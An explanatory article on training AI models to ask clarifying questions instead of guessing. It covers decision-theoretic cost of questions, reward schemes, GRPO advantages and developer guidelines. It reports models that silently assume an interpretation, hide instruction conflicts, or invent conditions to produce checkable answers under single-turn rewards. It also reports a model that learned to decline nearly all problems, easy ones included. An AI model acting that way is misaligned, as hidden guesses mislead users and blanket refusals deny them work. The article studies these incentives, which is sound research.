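# Rewarding AI models for asking clarifying questions instead of making silent assumptions

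## What is an ambiguous task, and what can a model do with one?

A clarifying question is one that an AI model asks to find out what a user means or to get information the user left out. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can ask such questions, or they can choose an interpretation of the instruction themselves and proceed without telling the user. Their behavior depends partly on how developers scored their replies in training, and researchers have begun to redesign that scoring to reward useful questions.

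Suppose a user asks a model for a function that removes the duplicates from a customer file. The file has three rows. The first is Ana Ruiz of 5 Mill Lane, with her family's shared email address. The second is Ben Ruiz, with the same postal and email addresses. The third is Ana again, at the same postal address but with her work email. If "duplicate" means the same email address, the first two rows are one customer, and a function that keeps the earlier row of each pair drops Ben. If it means the same name and postal address, the first and third rows are one customer, and Ben stays. Both functions run without errors and return two rows. The user wants to send one message per inbox, so only the email reading is right. The finished function is run against hidden tests, which the model cannot see, and it passes only if it uses that reading.

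*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) counts a question as ambiguous if it has several distinct interpretations that lead to different answers. In a file where nobody shared an email address or had two, both readings would return the same rows, so the question would not be ambiguous and there would be nothing to ask about.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition. A(q) is the set of valid solutions to a query q, and q is ambiguous when |A(q)| > 1. The user's intent is a set of preferences, P, which together with the query leaves exactly one solution. P is minimal, so removing any preference makes the query ambiguous again. The paper's example is a query about "seniority", which could mean age, rank in the organisation or joining date, and which still needs a threshold once the user has chosen one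 of these. The size of P is the number of points at which a model can go wrong. The customer file certainly has one (what makes two rows the same customer) and perhaps a second (which of the two rows to keep).

Taken literally, the condition |A(q)| > 1 would make nearly every programming request ambiguous, because there are many correct ways to write a function. Dutta and colleagues handle open-ended requests by including in P only what the user cares about. The model can make any reasonable assumption about everything else. In the three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) they adapted, P had 1.16 to 1.55 members on average, so one or two answers from the user would usually be enough.

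### Ambiguity and its neighbours

An underspecified task leaves out information that the model needs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give her dog, which has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The question has only one reading, but the model can't answer it without the dog's weight. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, where it is unclear which problem the user has in mind, from underspecified ones, where the problem is clear but a fact about the case is missing. *LHAW* (2026), which deals with long tasks for AI agents, adds that each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a potentially complete answer, whereas an underspecified request has no solution until the missing information is supplied.

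Ambiguity and missing information are hard to tell apart in practice. The customer request could also be described as missing a matching rule. In *HIL-BENCH*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) plant what they call blockers in coding and database tasks. They class "quick pit stops" with no stated duration as missing information, but "countries in the Middle East" as an ambiguous request. A guess is more likely to be right when a request is ambiguous than when information is missing. A model choosing between two readings of "duplicate" may well guess correctly, but it will almost never guess a dog's weight.

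Huang and colleagues also think that ambiguity is easier to detect than a missing value, because the competing readings are present in the request and the missing value is not. That seems too optimistic for the customer file, where the word "duplicate" looks clear until someone opens the file and finds the shared email address. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the blockers in their database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. The drop was concentrated in the missing and ambiguous items.

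Not every omission matters. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a software task as underspecified only if the missing information would stop an expert from producing a successful solution. *LHAW* tests omissions experimentally and classes a gap as critical to the outcome if agents that lack the information consistently fail.

Contradictory instructions are a different problem, because no reply can satisfy all of them. In an example from *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the user asks for an email of exactly five sentences, then later in the same request asks for at least ten. With the customer file, the user might ask the model to remove the duplicates and return as many rows as the original file had. Here too, the user can resolve the problem by saying which instruction takes priority.

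A user's clarification can't help with a question that has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues define this category as questions that stay unanswerable even if the user supplies further details. One example is which of the three Ruiz rows will still belong to a paying customer in twenty years.

Last, a question can be clear and have an answer that the model doesn't know. If the user asks for the postcode of 5 Mill Lane, the model should search for it, since asking the user would only hand the work back. Dutta and colleagues' results show that this problem is separate from ambiguity. They ran models on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with a program that played the user and corrected each wrong reading. Even after reaching the intended reading, Phi-4, an open model, answered correctly 34% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 65% of the time. The remaining errors seem to come from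 missing knowledge, which asking the user more questions would not fix.

### The possible responses

Faced with the customer request, a model can do one of five things.

| Response | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Silent assumption | A function that matches rows on name and postal address, with no mention of the choice |
| Stated assumption | The same function, and the sentence "I treated rows with the same name and postal address as one customer; tell me if you meant the same email address." |
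| Several answers | Two functions, one under the label "same email address" and one under "same name and postal address" |
| Clarifying question | "Do two rows count as the same customer if they share an email address, or if they share a name and postal address?" |
| Abstention | "I can't write this function, because the request doesn't settle what counts as a duplicate." |

A response that states its assumption can contain the same code as one that makes the assumption silently, but it adds a sentence telling the user what was assumed, so the user can catch the mistake if the assumption is wrong.

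Saparina and Lapata favour giving several answers at once. Their model lists up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. In one of their examples, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The user gets two database queries and picks one, without a further round of conversation. A single long answer that covers every reading can work for a history question, but there may be no natural way to blend two database queries into one. Saparina and Lapata accept that clarifying questions may suit requests with more than five readings better. Giving several answers also doesn't work for some actions. A model can safely offer two versions of a function, but an agent that has to delete rows from a live database can act on only one reading.

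Asking takes up the user's time and attention, which has to be set against the cost of a wrong guess. Abstention makes little sense for the customer file, since the user could resolve the problem in two words. It suits the unanswerable question much better. (The literature uses the term loosely. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses caveats or points out what is unclear in the question, so their "abstention" takes in some of what the table lists under other names.)

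Noticing a problem and telling the user about it are separate abilities. When He and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet whether an instruction contained a conflict, it scored 87.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When they gave it contradictory instructions to carry out, it asked for clarification in 36% of cases, resolved the conflict openly in 9%, and did not tell the user about the conflict in the remaining 55%.

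### Why a wrong reading can go unnoticed

People clear up ambiguities in passing. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) quote a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Clark and Brennan call this grounding, in which the two speakers try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion depends on what is at stake. Callers to British directory enquiries, who needed the number exactly right, repeated it back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

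People usually don't check this explicitly, because a fitting reply is itself evidence of understanding. If Barbara answers the question Alan asked, he assumes she understood it. This works as long as misunderstandings produce replies that sound wrong, but a misreading of an ambiguous request can produce one that sounds right. A function that matches on name and postal address is a fitting reply to someone who wanted duplicates removed, because it runs and returns two rows, just as the correct function would. The user has no reason to look again until the family inbox receives the mailing twice and Ana's work inbox receives nothing.

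By then the repair takes more work. Clark and Brennan observe that faults in conversation tend to compound, which is why speakers correct themselves quickly. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem in long exchanges with a model, where an early assumption shapes every later turn and becomes visible only in the final answer, if at all. Some older evidence suggests that models skip the checking. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write the next line for the teacher, counsellor or persuader in real conversations. Its lines were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the figure is only of historical interest.

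### How training scores a reply

A reward is a number that scores a model's output. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. What the model learns therefore depends largely on where the rewards come from.

Preference training uses comparisons. Someone reads two replies to the same instruction and picks the better one. Developers can train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and then use its predictions as rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes direct methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), that skip the reward model and train the language model on the compared pairs.

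The other common source is a checker, a program or reference answer used to decide automatically whether a result is correct. For code, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, which run the function on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common scheme that gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The checker for the customer function would run it on the three Ruiz rows and test that the output keeps both of Ana's and drops Ben's. A model that guessed the email reading would get the same reward of 1 as a model that asked first. Trinh and colleagues make this complaint about existing coding benchmarks.

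Many RLVR systems use group-relative training, best known through an algorithm called GRPO. As *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) explains, the procedure samples several outputs for the same prompt and judges each by its distance from the group's average reward:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and A_i, the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose a model writes the customer function eight times, five times with the email reading and three times with the other. The five email versions score 1 and the other three score 0, so the average is 0.625. Each email version gets an advantage of +0.375, and each of the others gets −0.625, which shifts the model towards matching on email. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would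 learn nothing from the task.

A single-turn reward scores one reply, before the user can respond. If that reply is only a question, it contains no function and fails the tests, so the reward can favour guessing. A multi-turn reward is calculated after the whole conversation, so the model can ask its question, receive the answer "same email address" and write the function before the tests are run.

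That requires someone to answer questions thousands of times, so training and testing normally use a simulated user, a program (usually another language model) that holds the full specification. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents shortened versions of 500 real software issues, while GPT-4o held the full text and answered questions from it. When the text didn't contain the answer, GPT-4o replied "I don't have that information". Dutta and colleagues restrict their simulated user's answers further, to the preferences in P. A model that asks how to match customers would be told about email addresses, while a model that asks something irrelevant would be told "Please proceed with your best judgment". If the model submits a wrong function without asking, this simulated user points out the preference that the function violates, which is more help than many real users would give. Both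 teams wanted to control how information entered the conversation so that they could see what a model does with it, and neither set out to imitate real people.

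## When is a question worth its cost?

A user might take ten seconds to answer a question about the customer file. If the user has left an agent running overnight, the same question could hold up the work until morning. Guessing avoids this delay, but some guesses will be wrong, and the harm from a wrong guess can range from none to a great deal.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the email reading of "duplicate" and 0.3 to the name-and-address reading. A function that does what the user wanted is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and asking costs c, which covers the user's time and any delay. A model that guesses should choose the email reading, which on average yields

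0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × L = 0.7 − 0.3L

A model that asks learns the right reading and yields 1 − c. Asking is therefore better when

1 − c > 0.7 − 0.3L, or c < 0.3(1 + L)

The 0.3 is the chance that the guess is wrong, and 1 + L is the gap between a right result and a wrong one. Their product is the average loss that an answer would prevent, so a question is worth asking if its cost is less than that.

If a wrong function does no harm (L = 0), perhaps because the user notices and throws it away, asking is better than guessing when c is below 0.3. Now suppose the function runs on the live customer database and deletes Ben's record, a harm of L = 4. Guessing then yields −0.5 on average, so asking is better for any c below 1.5. At c = 1.2, however, asking yields −0.2, which is better than guessing but worse than having no function. If the model can also decline the task, for a value of 0, it should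 do so when c is above 1.

If the likelier reading has probability p, the condition becomes c < (1 − p)(1 + L). At p = 0.95, the limit on c is 0.05 for the harmless mistake and 0.25 for the harmful one, so a model that is nearly sure of the user's meaning can still have good reason to check before it deletes anything. The model also needs a roughly accurate estimate of p. If it puts p at 0.99 without having opened the customer file, it will hardly ever ask, even if the rest of its calculation is sound.

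### Unclear and wrong answers

The analysis so far assumes that the user's answer always resolves the ambiguity. Real users may reply vaguely, for example with "the usual way", or misread the question and pick the wrong option. If half of all answers are so unclear that the model has to fall back on its guess, a question prevents only half as much loss, and the limit on c drops to 0.15(1 + L).

A wrong answer to a clarifying question does more damage than an unclear one. Suppose a model earns 1 for acting on the reading the user has in mind and loses L for acting on a different one, and its best guess is right with probability 0.7. Asking reduces the reward by c, and the user's answer is correct with probability a, whichever reading they have in mind. A model that asks and follows the answer has an expected reward of a − (1 − a)L − c, compared with 0.7 − 0.3L for guessing. Asking is therefore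 better when c < (a − 0.7)(1 + L).

| The user's answer | Asking pays when L = 0 if | Asking pays when L = 4 if |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | c < 0.3 | c < 1.5 |
| Correct 90% of the time, otherwise wrong | c < 0.2 | c < 1.0 |
| Correct 50% of the time, otherwise unclear | c < 0.15 | c < 0.75 |
| Correct 70% of the time, otherwise wrong | never | never |

In the last row, asking a question is useless even at zero cost, because the answer is no more reliable than the model's guess and so gives no reason to change that guess.

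### Choosing which question to ask

Decision theorists call 0.3(1 + L) the expected value of perfect information, meaning what it would be worth, on average, to learn the truth before acting. The idea goes back to the statistics and operations research of the 1960s. Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III applied it to clarifying questions in *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018). They wanted to rank the questions that a reader might ask about a post on a technical help forum, and scored each question q about a post p as

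EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a)

The sum runs over the possible answers a. P is the probability of each answer, and U is how useful the post would be with that answer added. Both factors matter. In one of the paper's examples, someone posts about a problem with the Ubuntu operating system. Asking which version they have is likely to produce a useful answer. Asking whether they run one particular version with one particular kernel would be very informative if the answer were yes, but the answer is almost certainly no.

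Rao and Daumé trained neural networks to estimate P and U from about 77,000 posts on three Stack Exchange sites, in which a commenter had asked for information and the poster had supplied it. On 500 posts judged by human experts, their method ranked questions better than the comparison systems did. However, their score doesn't include c, so it can be used to choose the best question for a post that is assumed to need one, but not to decide whether asking is better than attempting an answer.

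Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, put that decision at the centre. They treat the conversation as a game in which the user and the assistant share one reward but only the user knows the goal. The reward is the value of the final result minus the costs to the user, which can include reading questions, writing answers and receiving a wrong action. Their system, REVOIR, needs no training. It has a language model carry out a version of the calculation above before each reply:

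1. The model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. To value acting now, it drafts a reply, scores the reply against every hypothesis and takes the weighted average.
3. To value asking, it drafts several questions. For each one it picks a hypothesis, simulates the answer that such a user would give, updates the weights and estimates how good its reply would then be. It averages over the simulated answers and subtracts the cost of the exchange.
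4. It asks its best question only if that value is higher than the value of acting now.

For the customer file, step 2 would give 0.7 − 0.3L and step 3 would give 1 − c, if the model's weights and simulated answers were accurate.

A common alternative is to ask the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces the model's uncertainty about the user. That can favour questions with no bearing on the result. Learning whether the customers are businesses or households might tell the model a lot about the user's project without changing a line of the function. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that maximises information gain and compared it with the original on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, using a simulated user. The two versions gave answers of similar quality. But with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the information-gain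 version and a related method that asks until its uncertainty falls below a threshold needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

How much that saving matters depends on the penalty for asking a question, so the researchers also varied the penalty. Using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, they subtracted a fixed amount for each clarification from an answer score of 0 to 1. REVOIR had the best total once the penalty passed 0.008 and came second when there was no penalty.

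In the other test, ADAPT, an agent in a simulated kitchen does tasks such as making an omelette for a user with unstated preferences, like non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not met before, compared with 44% for a model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked by about 6 percentage points, but that comparison somewhat favors REVOIR because this version had examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied 49.5%, roughly the same as the agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

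### When the user can correct a guess

In the calculation so far, a wrong guess is final. Often the user can simply say "no, I meant email addresses" and get a second version. Suppose the correction costs k, including the wait, and the wrong version does no lasting harm. Guessing then yields

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − k) = 1 − 0.3k

which beats asking whenever 0.3k is less than c. If a correction costs the user no more than an answer would, guessing always wins, because the user has to correct the model three times in ten but would have to answer its question every time. This is the best argument for a stated assumption, since the user has to notice a mistake before correcting it.

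Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by running CondAmbigQA a second time, with a simulated user who corrected wrong answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions than before, even when the user's corrections were added to the count. Every other method they tested asked more. REVOIR adapts because its estimate of the value of acting includes what it would learn from a correction.

Giving a model more time to reason did not have the same effect. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers infer that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, and little of it to decide whether to ask.

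REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can guess when asking two questions would be better. Suppose the customer function depends on two choices, the matching rule and which row to keep, each with two equally likely options. The function scores 1 if both choices are right and 0 otherwise, and each question subtracts 0.3. Guessing both choices yields 0.25 on average. Asking about one and guessing the other yields 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so a system that considers one question at a time will guess both. Asking about both would yield 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and have not yet tested REVOIR with real users.

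### When the user's goal is still taking shape

REVOIR's users have a fixed goal and can answer questions about it. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the user could fully describe the goal from the start. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the true task and the user's current idea of it, which starts out vague and sharpens during the conversation. The assistant sees only the conversation, and at each turn it either keeps talking or commits to a task and starts work.

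In one example the true task is to buy a toy construction excavator for a child over three, and the user opens with "I need something to keep him busy". After every turn the researchers ask the model, in a separate conversation, to rank 15 candidate tasks, one of which is the true one. The score when the model commits is

1.5 × r − 0.02 × T

where r runs from 0, if the true task is ranked last, to 1, if it is ranked first, and T is the number of turns. Moving the true task up one place is worth about 0.107, so another turn pays for itself if it gains a fifth of a place on average. Talking is cheap under this rule.

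The formula has no term for L. Before the deduction for turns, a model earns 1.5 for ranking the right toy first and 1.39 for ranking it second, even though in the second case a shopper who received the model's top choice would get the wrong toy. As a result, a model that ranks the right product first less often can still score higher. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.4 ranked the true product first 13% of the time and scored 0.71, while Qwen3.5-397B did so 24% of the time and scored 0.59. For someone who wants the right product, how often a model ranks it first is a more useful measure than the score.

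By that measure, the 14 models did badly on the vaguest requests. On average they identified the true task in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional assignments and 32% of command-line programming tasks, compared with 7% for picking at random. Dai and colleagues report that people in the same setting scored 48% and outperformed all the models. Three individual results are higher than that (54% for Qwen3.5-35B on shopping, and 52% for GLM-5.1 and 61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on programming), so the human lead may not hold for every kind of task. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and newer models have since come out.

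Some failures came from starting work too soon. GPT-5.4 committed after about one or two turns in all three settings, and on the shopping tasks the GPT-5.4 models ended their conversations about as uncertain as they began. Longer conversations did not guarantee success. Qwen3.5-9B typically took six to eight turns but found the right product only 16% of the time. A vague user gives vague answers, as in the third row of the table above, so a model has to ask a question the user can answer and then use the reply.

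Both research teams set their own penalties for asking questions. Dai and colleagues use a penalty of 0.02 per turn, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use 0.0005 per question in the kitchen and no penalty for messages within a word limit on CondAmbigQA. Neither team measured how much an interruption burdens a person at work, so their results show how well a model decides under a given penalty, but not how large the penalty should be.

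### What developers tell their models

Companies that build and deploy models have to decide when a question is worth asking, and they do so mostly through written guidelines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists misunderstanding the task as a source of risk. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wants the model to identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

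The document also gives contrasting cases in its guideline on uncertainty, assumptions and questions. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, a name that several American cities share, the model should answer for the most likely city and note which one it assumed. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, the model should ask which team they mean, since the name could refer to New York's football team or San Francisco's baseball team. If a developer sends code to translate into another programming language, the model should return the translation without asking anything.

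The formula leads to the same decisions under plausible numbers. Suppose a wrong answer does no harm and the cost of a question, c, is 0.2. If the model is 90% sure which Rochester the user means, a question is worth only 0.1, so the model should guess. If the two Giants are equally likely, a question is worth 0.5, so it should ask. The code translation differs because c is higher. As OpenAI notes, a developer's application often consumes the model's output directly and needs it in a precise format. A question could break the program, and there may be nobody to answer it.

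OpenAI uses "guideline" for the weakest kind of instruction in the document, one that users and developers can override, even implicitly through context. A developer who never wants questions can therefore stop the model from asking them.

OpenAI has since updated the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the latest version as built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, a new section on context and memory requires the model to disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In one of the new examples, an agent that pays invoices automatically checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. Most such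 changes may be innocent, but a payment to a fraudster can be hard to recover, so asking is worthwhile even when p is high.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the latest version similar in philosophy to an earlier one. Under the new version, a model given an ambiguous request should cover every reading if it can and seek clarification as needed. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about hard cases. The invoice example is open to that objection, since hardly anyone would want the agent to pay without checking. A harder case would be an agent halfway through a long job that finds two reasonable ways to continue while the user is away.

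Anthropic and OpenAI have each published advice on that kind of case, with different emphases. In the constitution for its Claude models (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to seek clarification where there is genuine ambiguity. The best argument for this rule is that it reserves questions for when they are most useful. If the context already favours one reading, p is high and the model should proceed; otherwise, a short answer from the user can prevent hours of misdirected work. Anthropic also recognises that waiting for a person takes a lot of time on long tasks. It suggests that Claude ask its question and continue with other work in the meantime, or make its choices clear and reversible, and it considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

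OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide for developers (2025), by contrast, includes a sample instruction telling coding agents not to ask the user to confirm or clarify assumptions. The agent should choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it for the user to read afterwards. There is a good case for this too, because a programmer who hands over a task at midnight wants finished work in the morning, and version control makes most changes to code easy to undo. Suppose a question would waste the night, a loss of 0.5, and a wrong assumption would mean redoing the job, a loss of 1. With the same 0.7 chance of guessing right, asking yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and proceeding yields 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

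This works only if the programmer catches the mistake. If half of the wrong assumptions get past review and each does 4 units of harm once the code is in use, proceeding yields 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.1, and the agent should have asked. A programmer can easily miss a bad assumption listed at the end of a long report, and the more work the agent has built on it, the more there is to redo.

To account for differences in harm, the GPT-5 guide advises developers to set a separate uncertainty threshold for each tool. An agent would check with the user at a much lower level of uncertainty before making a payment or deleting a file than before running a search. Developers are often better placed than the model to set these thresholds because they know whether anyone will be available to answer and whether there is a backup.

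## Why do single-turn rewards teach models to guess?

During training, a question that would help a real user often earns no reward. Suppose a model gets many requests like the one about the customer file. It can implement either interpretation correctly 90% of the time, and the hidden tests follow the more likely interpretation in 70% of the tasks. If the model always guesses that interpretation, it earns an average reward of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A reply that only asks a question fails the tests and earns 0.

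Group-relative training turns this gap into pressure against asking. Standard GRPO divides the advantages described earlier by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose that out of eight attempts at the customer function, five pass, two fail and one asks a question. The rewards are five 1s and three 0s, with an average of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484. The advantages are

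- passing function: (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77
- failing function: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29
- question: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29

Training therefore discourages the question exactly as strongly as it discourages the two failed functions.

The tasks where the likelier reading is wrong do nothing to correct this. If the tests follow the name-and-address reading and all seven functions match on email, all seven fail. The question also scores 0, so the group produces no training signal. Asking loses ground when the guess is lucky and gains none when the guess is wrong. If one of the seven functions happens to use the other reading, it passes, and the model learns to favour that reading on similar tasks. It gets better at predicting the people who write tests, which is of little use to a customer who meant something else. (Stating the assumption doesn't help the score either, because the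 tests run only the code.)

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a general formula for this pressure when a model chooses between two kinds of reply. Applied to asking and guessing, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the average push towards asking from a group of n attempts is

(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (average reward for asking − average reward for guessing)

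where h is the probability that the model asks. With eight attempts and h = 1/8, the push is 7 × 0.125 × 0.875 × (0 − 0.63) = −0.48. At h = 0.01 it is only −0.04. The push weakens because the questions are disappearing, and it never changes direction. By then the model produces so few questions that a better reward, introduced later, would have little to work on.

The same reasoning applies to a model that admits it can't answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for declining to answer. An attempt therefore never scores lower than declining, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.

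### Paying a fixed credit for asking

If a developer simply rewards the model for asking, with a credit of, say, 0.3, a problem arises on tasks that are clear but hard. Unlike the customer request, a task of this kind has only one reasonable reading, and in this example the model's function passes 20% of the time.

| | Ambiguous task | Clear but hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting the task | 0.63 | 0.20 |
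| Asking, no credit | 0 | 0 |
| Asking, with a fixed credit of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Asking, with the result scored after the user answers | 0.90 − c | 0.20 − c |

With the credit, asking earns more reward on average than attempting on the hard task, where the user has nothing to clarify, but still earns less on the ambiguous one. The developer could raise the credit above 0.63, but asking would then also earn more than attempting on every clear task that the model solves less than 63% of the time. No single value works, because which option earns more depends only on the model's success rate, and that rate can be low because a task is difficult or because it is ambiguous. A useless question also earns the same credit as a good one.

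Bottman and Oblomkov tested a fixed payoff of this kind, with "I don't know" in place of a question. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It initially answered about 70% of them correctly. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ. Adding λ to all three payoffs and dividing by 1 + λ gives the scheme in the table, where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns λ/(1 + λ).

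Before training, the model declined 2% of the held-out test problems. After 100 training steps with a credit of about 0.37 for declining, it declined 1% in one run and 3% in another. With a credit of 0.65, it declined 3%. With a credit of 0.90, it declined at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. On those problems, answering would earn about 1 and declining only 0.90, so the rewards on those problems can't explain the change. The model probably learned to decline hard problems, and this spread to easy ones because an update made on one problem also shifts the model's behaviour on others.

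The right credit for declining also changes during training. At 0.75, declining initially earned more reward than answering, but the model's accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps and it went on answering 94% of the problems. At 0.90, its accuracy also rose, to between 77% and 80%, but it stopped answering before its accuracy could reach 90%. Too high a credit can therefore stop a model from learning tasks it would have mastered. The exact thresholds are rough because they come from one or two runs per setting on one small model, but the jump from almost no abstention to almost constant abstention is too large to attribute to chance.

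Developers can tune the credit for abstaining, as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does, or let it vary from question to question, as *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does. *TIAR* starts from a common scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An attempt with success rate p earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining scores higher whenever p is below 0.5, whatever the question. *TIAR* estimates p from the attempts in each group and adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of an abstention. This raises the advantage of abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong and lowers it on those it usually gets right.

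In a single training run, this adjustment beat the fixed scheme on 17 of 31 sets of test questions, a small gain. It makes sense for facts that the model doesn't know, but it would make matters worse if applied to questions for the user. Five of the seven customer functions passed, so p is 0.71 and the adjustment is −0.43, which would discourage asking even more. The clear but hard task would get +0.6, which would encourage asking even though the task is clear.

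### Scoring the result after the user answers

With a multi-turn reward, a model that asks learns the right reading, codes it correctly 90% of the time and pays c for the question, so asking earns 0.9 − c. That beats guessing when

0.9 − c > 0.63, or c < 0.27

In the earlier calculation, the limit for a harmless mistake was 0.3. It is lower here because the model's code fails a tenth of the time even when the model interprets the request correctly.

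On the clear but hard task, the user's answer doesn't help, so asking lowers the reward from the 0.2 for attempting the task straight away to 0.2 − c. The multi-turn reward thus distinguishes ambiguity from difficulty without anyone having to label the tasks.

The training signal also changes. Let c be 0.1. In the group where five functions pass and two fail, an eighth attempt that asks and then passes scores 0.9 and gets an advantage of +0.38, compared with +0.61 for a guess that passes. In the group where all seven guesses fail, the attempt that asks gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The model therefore learns to ask mainly from tasks where its default interpretation is wrong, and these tasks produced no signal under the single-turn reward.

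This works only if the model asks questions often enough during training for the reward to reinforce asking. A model that asks once in a thousand attempts will produce a question in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts. Developers may first have to show it examples of good questions. Simulating a user for every task also costs more than running a set of tests.

### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of single-turn rewards in actual training. They studied refusals to answer unanswerable questions rather than clarifying questions, but the incentive is the same. They trained four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), each on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem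 came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They used PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of GRPO.

The researchers tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 math word problems from UMWP, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware (one asks where all aliens are located), and 246 competition problems that they had altered and checked. After training, all four models refused less often on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP fell from 30% to 8%, and the largest drops were more than 80% of the original rate.

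One of the altered problems shows what replaced the refusals. Someone writes a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number was erased? In the original problem, the numbers begin with 1. The altered version omits this, so there are many possible answers. The model with standard training silently assumed that there were 18 numbers so that it could produce something a checker could score. It then did some algebra and answered 37.

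To restore the refusals, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by, for example, deleting a condition or making it vague or unrealistic. On these problems, "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. On the answerable problems, "I don't know" still earned 0. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused after standard training and after training with the 10% mixture.

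| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
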